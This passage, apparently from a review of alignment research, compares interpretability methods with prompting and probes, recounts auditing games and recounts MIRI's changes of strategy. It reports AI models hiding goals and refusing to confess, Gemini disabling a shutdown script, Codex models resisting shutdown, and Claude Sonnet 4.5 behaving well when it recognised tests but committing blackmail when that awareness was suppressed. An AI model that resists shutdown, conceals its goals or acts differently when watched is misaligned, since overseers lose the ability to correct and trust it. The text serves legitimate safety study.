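Later research supports both sides. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reports that the best possible edits at randomly chosen locations can change behaviour as much as retraining the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited part was responsible for the behaviour. But Phillip Guo, Aaquib Syed and colleagues found in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) that location matters when removing knowledge. They compared several ways of choosing which components to retrain. The removal held up better against rephrased questions and attempts to teach the fact again when they chose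 the components that look up facts about a subject than when they chose components for their effect on the output.

The two findings are compatible, because an edit can override a fact without removing the original, which a differently worded question may still retrieve. Developers can therefore ignore the mechanism when they only want to correct an answer, but may need to understand it to remove dangerous knowledge.

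### Sparse autoencoders

Most of the other comparisons involve *sparse autoencoders*, the tool that Wang and colleagues used to find the toxic persona direction. At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, and any one number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few *features*, drawn from a very large set, and then tries to rebuild the original list from them. Training minimises

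(reconstruction error)² + λ × (number of active features),

where λ sets how strongly it favours using few features. In some of the autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma models, only about 10 of 131,000 features are active at a time. Another AI model then reads the texts that activate a feature and writes a label for it, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". The hope was that these features would be the network's real parts. Researchers could then detect a concept by watching its feature, or control the model by turning the feature up or down.

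### Steering toward a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on two Gemma models, with 500 concepts for each of four layers. In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working a given concept into its answer. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

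In the detection test, each method had to pick out the texts that contained the concept. Some of the other texts were decoys that used a related word in another sense. The score is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
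| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

*Difference in means* takes a network's average internal activity on texts with a concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. A *linear probe* learns a weighted sum of the activity that separates the two groups of texts. Both methods use the network's internals, but they need only labelled examples, not an account of what the network's parts are.

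Prompting was by far the best method for steering. When Wu and colleagues compared the methods concept by concept, prompting beat the autoencoder 94.5% of the time, counting ties as half a win. For detection, even counting words worked much better than using the feature whose label matched the concept.

The table also shows that the linear probe was nearly the best method for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick a better autoencoder feature for each concept, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering became slightly worse. Within a single network, a direction that reliably indicates a concept may have little effect when used for steering, like the warning sign in the loophole example.

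### Were the labels wrong?

Wu and colleagues attributed the autoencoders' poor scores partly to their labels, which often describe single words and miss broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested that explanation. They took posts from Stack Exchange, question-and-answer websites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on the rest, and kept the 50 best matches.

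Steering with these features worked much better. On several of the websites it came close to LoRA. In AxBench, LoRA had scored about 0.6 on the same model, and the autoencoder less than 0.2. Prompting still did better than steering, but the gap mostly closed when Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at whether the concept appeared in the answer.

AxBench's result had both causes. Many feature labels were wrong, and correcting them recovered much of the lost performance. The features with accurate labels did control their concepts, but steering with them still worked no better than adding a sentence to the prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in a product. They also note that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. That training is a good reason to use a prompt when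 someone only needs the model to mention baseball.

Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, so the improvement doesn't apply to autoencoder features in general. Their chosen features steered better than random ones even when both groups had their original labels, so some of the gain came from selecting good features rather than relabelling them.

### Detecting harmful requests

A model that follows instructions is easy to control by prompting. Detecting harmful intent is harder, because users try to disguise it. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested autoencoders on this task because they expected autoencoders to have an advantage.

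They reasoned that an ordinary linear probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, and that a detector using only a few meaningful features should ignore those patterns and handle unfamiliar requests better. They trained both kinds on about 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, and tested them on about 3,900 prompts from other sources with new jailbreaks.

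The prediction was wrong. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on the same 0-to-1 scale as in AxBench. A single autoencoder feature couldn't properly separate the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, where they were predicted to do better. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

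The autoencoders did help find a problem in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before the main comparison. Removing them also helped the linear probe, so the final scores understate what the autoencoders contributed.

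But a simpler method might have found the same flaw. Kantamneni and Engels (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found similar problems in datasets by looking at the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe. They also found that when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, autoencoders sometimes did better on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they had looked hard for a strong baseline. Researchers never checked many earlier successes of mechanistic methods in this way.

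Smith and colleagues could not fully explain their result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the network. If so, even a perfect autoencoder would offer no small set of features to watch, and losing the comparison would not be evidence that it had identified the network's concepts incorrectly. Alternatively, the autoencoder may have missed some of those concepts.

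One of their measurements supports the second explanation. When they trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the network's activity instead of on the activity itself, the score barely changed on familiar prompts but dropped by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had therefore lost information that mattered for the task. They suspect that several causes contributed.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested autoencoders on artificial data with features the researchers had built in. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features. Artificial data may be harder or easier to decompose than a language model's activity, so these percentages don't directly apply to language models.

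### Finding a hidden goal

Prompting and linear probes require someone to name the concept first. Mechanistic methods might be more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Anthropic tested this with an auditing game, which Samuel Marks and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a language model a list of 52 invented flaws in the systems that score answers during training, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also began to exploit the others, so its hidden goal was to please the scoring system, and it avoided admitting this.

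Four teams who had not been told what was wrong with the model had up to three days to find out. Three had its weights and training data, and all three succeeded, using autoencoders, prompt attacks and searches of the data. The fourth team, which could only chat with the model, failed.

The game shows that access helped, but not which kind of access. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, which included a small number of suspicious documents describing the flaws. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) points out that some of the solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search", which matches text by meaning instead of by exact words. Marks and colleagues later compared techniques and found that an ordinary semantic search of the training data was a strong baseline. The autoencoder's features had also led investigators to the right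 answer, so this result is consistent with the mechanism being correct but offering no great advantage over an easier method. Real training data might not contain such obvious clues.

One model and four teams are too few to support firm conclusions. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for the same purpose in *AuditBench*. They implanted 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

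The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most tests it had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated each audit 16 times.

| Extra tool | Looks inside the model? | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
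| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with prompts from a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box methods. Their advantage came from the helper model, which wrote many varied prompts. Without it, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference for models trained on example conversations. Autoencoders helped little with any type of model.

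The comparison wasn't quite even, because the autoencoder tool reported activity from 50 generic prompts, while the agent could give the helper model hints about what to try. A behaviour that appears only in special circumstances, such as a secret loyalty, might leave few traces in the answers to generic questions. Better prompts might have improved the autoencoder tool's results.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced accurate evidence about the model that didn't help the agent. The agent used the tools too little, failed to separate useful signals from noise, or didn't form a hypothesis from the evidence. A more skilled investigator might get more from the same tools.

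These audits test whether an investigator can discover a problem, such as a model flattering its users. The investigator still has to find out which change would stop the flattery.

### Simple methods first

By late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer had complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main aim. It decided to judge projects by a *proxy task*, a measurable task on current models that stands in for something researchers will need to do with future ones. Researchers were to try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, linear probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop complicated methods only if these failed.

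One reason was the team's experience with autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 improving how well autoencoders reconstruct a network's activity with few features, without knowing how much improvement would make them useful. The team learned more from testing a prediction on harmful intent, though it still considers autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

The team investigated one of its own cases by reading a model's reasoning and changing its prompt. While working through a set of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. In its written reasoning, the model seemed confused by two instructions that it couldn't both follow, rather than driven by self-preservation. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied. Later tests by Palisade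 Research found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted.

The fix came from an explanation of the cause, although nobody had looked inside the network. This is evidence that understanding why a failure happens is useful, and that this understanding doesn't have to come from the network's internals.

In another case, working with a model's internals allowed an intervention that was hard to achieve by other means. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found a misbehaviour rate of 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers led by Jack Lindsey weakened the internal direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The model could recognise text written by AI, which ruled out most easy ways of producing more realistic tests, the obvious alternative. Google DeepMind could not think of another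 method it expected to do better.

The successful direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did not improve on it. The researchers needed only a rough model, in which awareness of being tested suppressed bad behaviour. Even this model may be wrong, because the direction might also contain something related to misbehaviour, so that weakening it created the behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind thinks this is unlikely but important to check. Several other directions also stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not make it commit blackmail.

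The rules of a proxy task can determine which method performs best. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang tried to prevent a model from learning an unwanted lesson without changing its training data. They succeeded by removing the internal directions for unwanted concepts during training, which also works against emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompting would break the rule because it adds an instruction to the training examples. But developers can usually do that, so for most of them inoculation prompting is the baseline to beat.

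### Replies in defence of fuller understanding

In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that people can rarely foresee how a major discovery will be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have justified their work by benefits they expected within ten years. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. Ngo's argument supports funding some open-ended research, but it doesn't identify any choice of intervention that developers could make better today with a more complete mechanistic model.

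Lindsey's team finds measurable tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not for guiding the search. Its work on test awareness began when the researchers wondered what would happen if they made the model believe it was in real use. They were not trying to raise the blackmail rate, and aiming for that would have spoiled the result. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects more broadly to judging interpretability by a chosen metric. Google DeepMind itself warns that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching only open admissions.

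Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, made the most direct case for choosing interventions through a full mechanistic model in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares studying behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout reveals little, while a debugger can expose several false assumptions at once. He expects a full mechanistic model to help most when behaviour alone can't distinguish between hypotheses, for instance when a model may be scheming against its developers. Gemini's written reasoning revealed its confusion, but a scheming model might write misleading reasoning.

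Mechanistic methods could plausibly outperform simpler ones on serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly, but the evidence is still thin. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough for these failures. The models in AuditBench resemble such a case because their developers trained them to conceal something, and black-box tools still did best. However, a model that had learned to deceive on its own might hide things differently.

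Gao also argues that a fix is more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to fail with a warning, if its developers know why it works. This applies Wentworth's argument about reuse to fixes. AxBench and the tests on harmful intent don't address it, because researchers tested each method on the same model they had built it for. A prompt or linear probe that scores best in these tests could stop working on the next model without anyone knowing why, though researchers would also have to find an autoencoder's features again.

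## Agendas built on models that could not be tested

Many alignment researchers work on problems that will appear only in AI systems nobody has built yet, so they can't score their methods against a baseline. They may act on a model for years before any evidence exposes a false assumption in it. A few have published accounts of what they assumed and where they went wrong. Researchers who quietly drop an agenda leave no such account, so nobody can estimate from these cases how often agendas fail. The cases are more useful for learning how researchers discover a mistake and what they do next.

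### MIRI's search for new foundations

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, in 2000. Its first plan was to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because the founders assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment instead. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", the mathematics of how an idealised agent should reason and make decisions.

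In 2017 MIRI added a programme that relied more on engineering, and it kept the technical details secret. In *2018 Update*, its executive director, Nate Soares (2018), explained the reasoning. Developers build modern AI by gradient descent, which adjusts a network in many small steps to improve its score. Soares expected this to produce systems too opaque to align, even if researchers made great progress on robustness. He compared gradient descent to evolution, which selected for genes that spread but produced humans who invented birth control. Training an AI system for one goal might likewise produce a system that pursues another.

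Soares thought people could not prevent this because their ideas about "optimisation" and "aiming" were still confused. MIRI therefore worked on what he called *deconfusion*, which means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity. It baffled the best mathematicians of 1700, but students can now learn to reason about it correctly. MIRI hoped to go further and find a new way of building powerful AI that would be transparent from the start.

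The plan needed at least four things to be true:

- AI systems that developers build by gradient descent would be too opaque to align.
- Some other method could be as widely applicable, even if it was slower.
- MIRI could make enough progress before anyone built AGI, and the developers would use what it had learned.
- MIRI's researchers could recognise progress long before it had any practical use.

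The last assumption made the others hard to check. Soares wrote that, for the time being, people would have to judge the work mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. He and his colleagues relied on their own long-term models to tell which small achievements were signs of progress. They used the same understanding to choose the work and to decide whether it was succeeding.

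In 2018 Soares reported that nobody involved expected the research to die soon. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, he wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory.

Valentine's first test of a gears-level model is how much its owner could infer from a failed prediction. MIRI's model did badly on it. Each of Soares's three explanations would call for a different response, such as changing how the team worked, allowing more time or giving up the theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to different experiments.

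The failure didn't make MIRI's leaders any more hopeful about other people's approaches. This was consistent, because their own approach could fail even if they were right that AI systems trained by gradient descent would be too opaque to align. But for the same reason, three years of work had produced little evidence about whether they were right.

Some black-box evidence had already suggested that the research might not succeed. In 2017 the person who ran technical safety grants at one of MIRI's funders estimated about a 10% chance that MIRI's agent-foundations research would be very helpful. This reviewer had found no case in which a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system, and few of the AI researchers consulted thought the approach promising. Soares described the newer programme as closely related to the older one, so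 the doubts applied at least partly to both. One failure doesn't prove that 10% was a good estimate, and research with a small chance of success can be worth funding. But the reviewer also said that successfully applying such a description to an existing AI system would raise the estimate most, and researchers could have tried that without waiting for AGI.

According to MIRI (2024), it began to retreat from alignment research in late 2020 and turned towards public awareness and governance in 2023. By then its leaders had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of them had expected, and the public and policymakers took warnings about extinction more seriously than the leaders had expected. One person at MIRI dissented, arguing that research was still what the organisation did best and that technical evidence would persuade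 regulators better than philosophical argument. MIRI closed its agent-foundations team in 2024. Abram Demski (2024), who lost his job at MIRI, reported the closure in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. By the end of 2025 MIRI (2025) was raising money to warn people about the race to superintelligence.

MIRI has twice given up a central part of its plan, which many organisations never do. Its present strategy still depends on the diagnosis it has not been able to test. However, a campaign to halt AI development depends on less of that diagnosis than the research did, because it requires only that alignment is unlikely to succeed in time, whatever the reason.

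### Predicting the first dangerous AI

Seth Herd spent 23 years in a laboratory that built neural-network models of the brain, and now works on alignment. In his 2026 agenda, he argues that most of the field makes one of two unstated assumptions. People who study current AI models assume that dangerous ones will be similar, while those who study idealised agents assume that nobody can know what dangerous ones will be like. Herd instead tries to predict the design of the first AI system able to take over from humans, in enough detail to foresee how its alignment might fail. Developers could then prepare specific fixes, even if they had little time. He defends this approach with Wentworth's argument that gears-level models are investments that are rare because they take so much work to build.

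Herd thinks it 50% to 90% likely that this system will be a large language model with some human-like abilities that current ones lack, including lasting memory, planning, and the ability to notice its own errors. He expects developers to align it much as they do now, but thinks the new abilities will change the result. For example, a system that keeps learning while people use it may drift away from the goals its developers trained into it. One fix he proposes is an independent review, in which a separate copy of the model checks each plan before the system carries it out.

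Some of Herd's predictions can already be judged. In 2023 he focused on software that runs a language model in a loop of planning prompts and gives it a searchable memory. He now says he was largely wrong about how fast the new abilities would arrive and in what order. AutoGPT, the best-known program of this kind, and its imitators did not quickly become useful. He was right that developers would work hard on step-by-step reasoning. Herd graded these predictions himself and only in broad terms, so the record is weak evidence either way.

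Someone who misjudges how quickly capabilities will arrive can still choose the right fix, just as the researcher who overstated the loophole's effect still closed the right one. Misjudging the order can do more damage, because someone who expected lasting memory to arrive before long reasoning would prepare for drift first and might neglect the question of whether an AI model's written reasoning can be trusted.

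Herd kept the core of his model and revised the timing. Independent review has also held up, and he points out that some coding agents now include a minimal version of it. But developers may not have needed his model to think of it. In his interview with Wiblin, Shah said that Google DeepMind had always planned to monitor its AI systems, and that outside research gave it a way to evaluate the monitoring, including a distinction between AI models that developers can trust and ones they can't. Shah said this research, by Redwood Research, was the most useful work his team had received from outside.

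An agenda's usefulness depends heavily on the kind of AI it assumes. Steven Byrnes's rival agenda, *My AGI safety research* (2026), assumes that human intelligence comes mainly from one large learning algorithm centred on the brain's cortex, which is different from language models and more powerful. He has worked on the same threat since 2019. Herd accepts that such a system might arrive first, in which case a review step designed for language models may not protect against it. If Herd is right, some of Byrnes's work prepares for a machine that will come too late to matter. Continued progress in language models supports Herd's view somewhat, but it can't refute Byrnes, because he claims only that something more powerful is possible.

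### A reversal that experiments could test

People first wanted to add alignment research to training data and later wanted to filter it out. Shah used this reversal to argue against binding safety commitments, because a company that had committed to adding such text would now be stuck with that policy. One reason for the reversal was the fear that a model trained on text about malicious AI may take on that character. Researchers changed their minds before the first controlled study of this idea appeared. In that study, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with almost everything about AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus invented articles, papers and stories, which made up about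 1% of the total. The AI characters in one model's extra documents behaved well in high-stakes situations, and those in the other's behaved badly.

The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of which served the AI's own power or survival. The invented documents covered the situations in the first group of questions but not the second.

| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
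|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

These results support the fear about malicious characters, but not quite the new policy. The filter removed over 9% of all documents, far more than just alignment research, so the effect of removing that research alone is unknown. The most successful method was to add text, though not the kind people had wanted to add a few years earlier.

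Much of the benefit survived further training. After all four models had the same training in helpfulness and safety, the model pretrained on stories of well-behaved AI still chose badly 9% of the time when prompted to behave well, compared with 34% for the one pretrained on ordinary text. In the online summary of *Alignment Pretraining*, the researchers add that harmless extra training moved models back towards their rates from before the safety training. But the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI did better after safety training than the one pretrained on ordinary text, which goes against the simple mechanism. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

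A reader of *Alignment Pretraining* suspected that the effect was large because the added documents closely resembled the test. The second group of questions only partly addresses this concern, because the same AI model wrote both groups in the same format.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a harder test of the same documents. OpenAI took a model about the size of its o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents, another on the same number of bad ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason, without any safety training. On the original questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On five of seven chat tests, it made little difference whether the documents had been good or bad. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. On one benchmark,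 the copy trained on bad documents behaved better than the copy trained on good ones.

OpenAI may have used too little text, about 340 million tokens (word fragments) compared with about 5.5 billion in the original study. It also added the text only late in training and didn't test filtering. But a developer who had relied on the original study alone would have expected the good documents to have a much larger effect than OpenAI found.

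Neither study examined whether reading alignment research makes an AI model better at helping with that research or at evading safeguards. Testing the effect on evasion would require a model that is both misaligned and skilled enough to use the information. Filtering could therefore still be the right policy because it might keep models from getting better at evasion, but that reason has no experimental support so far.

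### Whether theory can get far without new data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that this kind of uncertainty should worry anyone who hopes to solve alignment by thought alone. At each step of an argument there are many possible next steps, and most lead nowhere useful. People are also never quite sure of their premises or deductions. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, an argument with 20 steps has only a 36% chance of being right throughout, unless some observation reveals an error along the way.

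Millidge thinks fields without new data split into schools. A charismatic founder supplies the main arguments and followers fill in the details. The schools debate constantly but can't settle their disputes, because the little evidence they have fits every school's views. He sees this pattern in astronomy before the telescope and in most of medicine before the twentieth century. High intelligence doesn't prevent it, and he suspects it has happened in particle physics, where new experimental evidence has become very hard to obtain.

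Millidge argues that useful technology has often come before theory. Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine in 1712 and James Watt greatly improved the design in the 1760s, but Sadi Carnot didn't explain the limits of such engines until the nineteenth century. Millidge chose his examples from memory and didn't count cases, so they illustrate his claim more than they prove it. He considers Einstein's general theory of relativity the main exception. He doubts that the special theory counts, because physicists already had puzzling observations to explain.

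A 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo resembles the disputes Millidge describes. Yudkowsky argued that any AI system able to make plans that change the world must reason about consequences in a way that is dangerous by default. In the record that Shah and Yudkowsky later discussed, Ngo said he couldn't tell whether this idea was precise enough to predict anything, and he asked for impressive predictions made in advance.

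Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was treating the idea like Newton's theory of gravity, when it was more like calculus or probability theory. He said that nobody expects calculus to lead to the discovery of a planet, and that the proper question is how people know the planets' movements fit the mathematics. Ngo agreed about calculus, because its use in mechanics is so well defined that it leaves little room for confusion. But he pointed out that people easily misapply other abstractions, as when they extend evolutionary theory to culture.

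Yudkowsky's answer explains why an abstraction need not make bold predictions of its own. But researchers still need evidence that real AI systems resemble the abstraction, and getting it requires observing those systems.

Millidge grants that nobody could safely experiment on an AGI for long. He proposes deliberately producing deception and other feared failures in weak AI models, and using the results to build a theory that might extend to strong ones. Later work on emergent misalignment has followed this pattern. He says his plan would fail, and he would share Yudkowsky's pessimism, if nothing learned from weaker systems applied to stronger ones and nobody could contain a strong one long enough to study it.

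Soares argued in 2022 that AI systems are likely to undergo a "sharp left turn", when their abilities suddenly extend far beyond their training but their good behaviour does not. He compares this to humans gaining most of their abilities from culture instead of genes. Tests before that point would reveal little about behaviour after it. Some colleagues had told him they would change their minds if language models proved unusually bad at ethical questions. He answered that his model doesn't predict this, or much further warning of any kind.

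If Soares is right, quick experiments are a poor guide to which research matters. He therefore judges an agenda by whether it would solve the central problem if it achieved its aims. He praised Wentworth's research on whether different minds naturally arrive at the same concepts for meeting this standard, although he expected it to fail. He dismissed several more practical proposals because he thought they assumed away the hard part.

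Soares's argument has a serious drawback. A model that predicts no further warning can't lose support when no warning appears, so someone who holds it by mistake has little chance of finding out. Its supporters should therefore be able to point to strong evidence they already have, although being hard to test doesn't make the model false.

Shah takes a position between these two. He told Wiblin that AI abilities have so far grown smoothly with computing power and research effort, and he expects this to continue. But he thinks a model's tendency to misbehave could change a lot between versions, because small differences in training can have large effects on it. If he is right, researchers can use current models to predict future abilities, but they have to test behaviour again in every new version.

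### Searching under the streetlight

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares most alignment researchers to the drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth explains how this could happen without anyone being dishonest. Suppose two newcomers each spend a few months on a problem. One chooses a hard problem, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for another field. The other chooses an easier problem, produces small results, and keeps his enthusiasm and funding. If this happens many times, the field fills with people working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

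He adds a psychological explanation, that when people glimpse the hard part of a problem and see no way to begin, they turn back to something easier and then find reasons for doing so. He also thinks AI companies favour theories of alignment that allow them to keep racing. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physicist with a doctorate, and giving them a community of their own.

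Wentworth notes that the easy problems could also be the right ones. So his selection argument gives a reason not to treat a method's popularity as evidence of its value, but it can't show that popular methods are worthless. He relies on separate arguments about each method to make that case.

A critical reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is correct prioritisation by tractability, meaning how likely work is to make progress. If a full solution would be worth 100 times as much as a partial safeguard, a researcher should prefer the safeguard when it is more than 100 times as likely to succeed. Wentworth would probably answer that partial safeguards are worth almost nothing against an AI system much smarter than humans, so no difference in tractability could justify them. Tractability is a fair criterion, but people who disagree about the value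 of partial success will reach opposite conclusions when they apply it.

Leo Gao objected on different grounds, arguing that in every field most work is poor and incentives are bad, yet a few people still make progress. He compared the critics of practical alignment research to the linguists and computer-vision experts who dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching that missed the essence of language. Their criticism was partly accurate, but neural networks turned out to be a large step forward, so work can make progress on a hard problem even when it doesn't seem to address the hardest part.

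Wentworth answered that his complaint was about which work becomes popular, not how much of it is poor. He suggested asking whether research would still be relevant once the rest of the problem had been solved and other things had changed. Gao pointed out that the most important work in AI had often been unpopular too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and the paper showing how performance improves with scale drew little notice at first. The two agreed more than expected about interpretability, the study of networks' internals. Wentworth said it might plausibly be on course to deal with the core problems if there were about ten times as much time left.

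Another reader complained that critics like Wentworth keep saying a project ignores the hard part without using the project's details to explain why it would fail. This reader had seen researchers change direction when someone did explain. A reviewer found Wentworth's descriptions of streetlight searching and of turning away from hard problems insightful, but thought that people with good research taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming at the central problem.

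MIRI's history bears on both sides of this dispute. Its researchers deliberately worked where they thought the solution lay, and after three years they couldn't tell whether they had done the research badly or chosen the wrong direction. The pretraining experiments were easier and produced clear results within months, but only about the one mechanism that was easy to test.

### Safeguards, and the evidence for them

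Several habits might help researchers who have to act on a model before they can test it. Few of these habits have been compared with working without them, so most of the support for them comes from argument and single cases.

Researchers can list their assumptions and give the support for each, as Google DeepMind did in its 2025 approach to AGI safety. It assumes, for instance, that AI will continue to come from current methods, and that abilities won't jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow gradually. The second assumption allows the company to test safeguards on one generation of AI before building the next. The list makes it easy to see where critics disagree. Byrnes rejects the first assumption and Soares the second. There is no evidence yet that the list has led to better choices. But if MIRI had stated in 2018 what would show each of its assumptions to be wrong,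 Soares might have been able to say more in 2020 about which one had failed.

Writing down predictions before starting has somewhat better support. According to MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions*, a senior researcher there forecast each year how much progress MIRI would make in each research area. Checking such forecasts can show that work is going slowly, but not whether it would matter if it succeeded. Predictions about AI systems themselves are more informative. For example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its priorities partly because the prediction about autoencoders and harmful requests failed.

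The best evidence favours building small test cases of a feared failure. Betley and colleagues could discover an early form of inoculation prompting only because they had a version of the failure to experiment on. OpenAI's study shows the value of a second test case that looks less like the training data. A small test case can still mislead researchers, just as heart rhythm was a misleading proxy for doctors before the arrhythmia trial.

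Conditions for stopping are harder to get right. MIRI's reason for giving up was sensible. Alignment researchers have a deadline, and they may have to drop slow work for something more likely to succeed. But Soares described a sense that progress was too slow, not a threshold MIRI had chosen beforehand. A threshold would have made it harder to carry on out of loyalty to the idea. If Wentworth is right about selection, though, a rule such as "stop after a year without published results" would drive people towards easy problems even faster. A better rule for MIRI might have been to stop if, after two years, the new methods could not make even a small AI program easier to understand.

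Researchers can also prefer fixes that several models recommend. Suppose someone gives one account of the danger a 40% chance of being right, and a fix designed for it would remove 80% of the risk if the account is right and none otherwise. That fix removes 32% of the risk on average, so a cruder fix that removes 40% under every account is better. Monitoring is a plausible example because it could catch an AI agent that is scheming, one that has misunderstood its instructions, or one whose goals have drifted as Herd fears. Shah expects it to be central to the case for Gemini's safety in the medium term. But the advantage disappears if all the accounts share a false assumption, such as that the monitor can interpret what it observes.

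The same problem limits what a field gains by spreading its effort. Soares wrote that if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely uncorrelated agendas, he would start to think the odds were good, even if he doubted every one of them. If each agenda independently has a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 26% with ten agendas and 95% with a hundred. But if all hundred depend on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being false, that chance falls to about 50%, even if each agenda's overall chance is still 3%. Adding more agendas that share the assumption would hardly raise it.

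The number of agendas in a field is therefore a poor measure of how well the field is protected against a false assumption. Herd and Byrnes disagree about what the first dangerous AI will be, so a funder who supports both is better protected than one who supports two projects on aligning language models.
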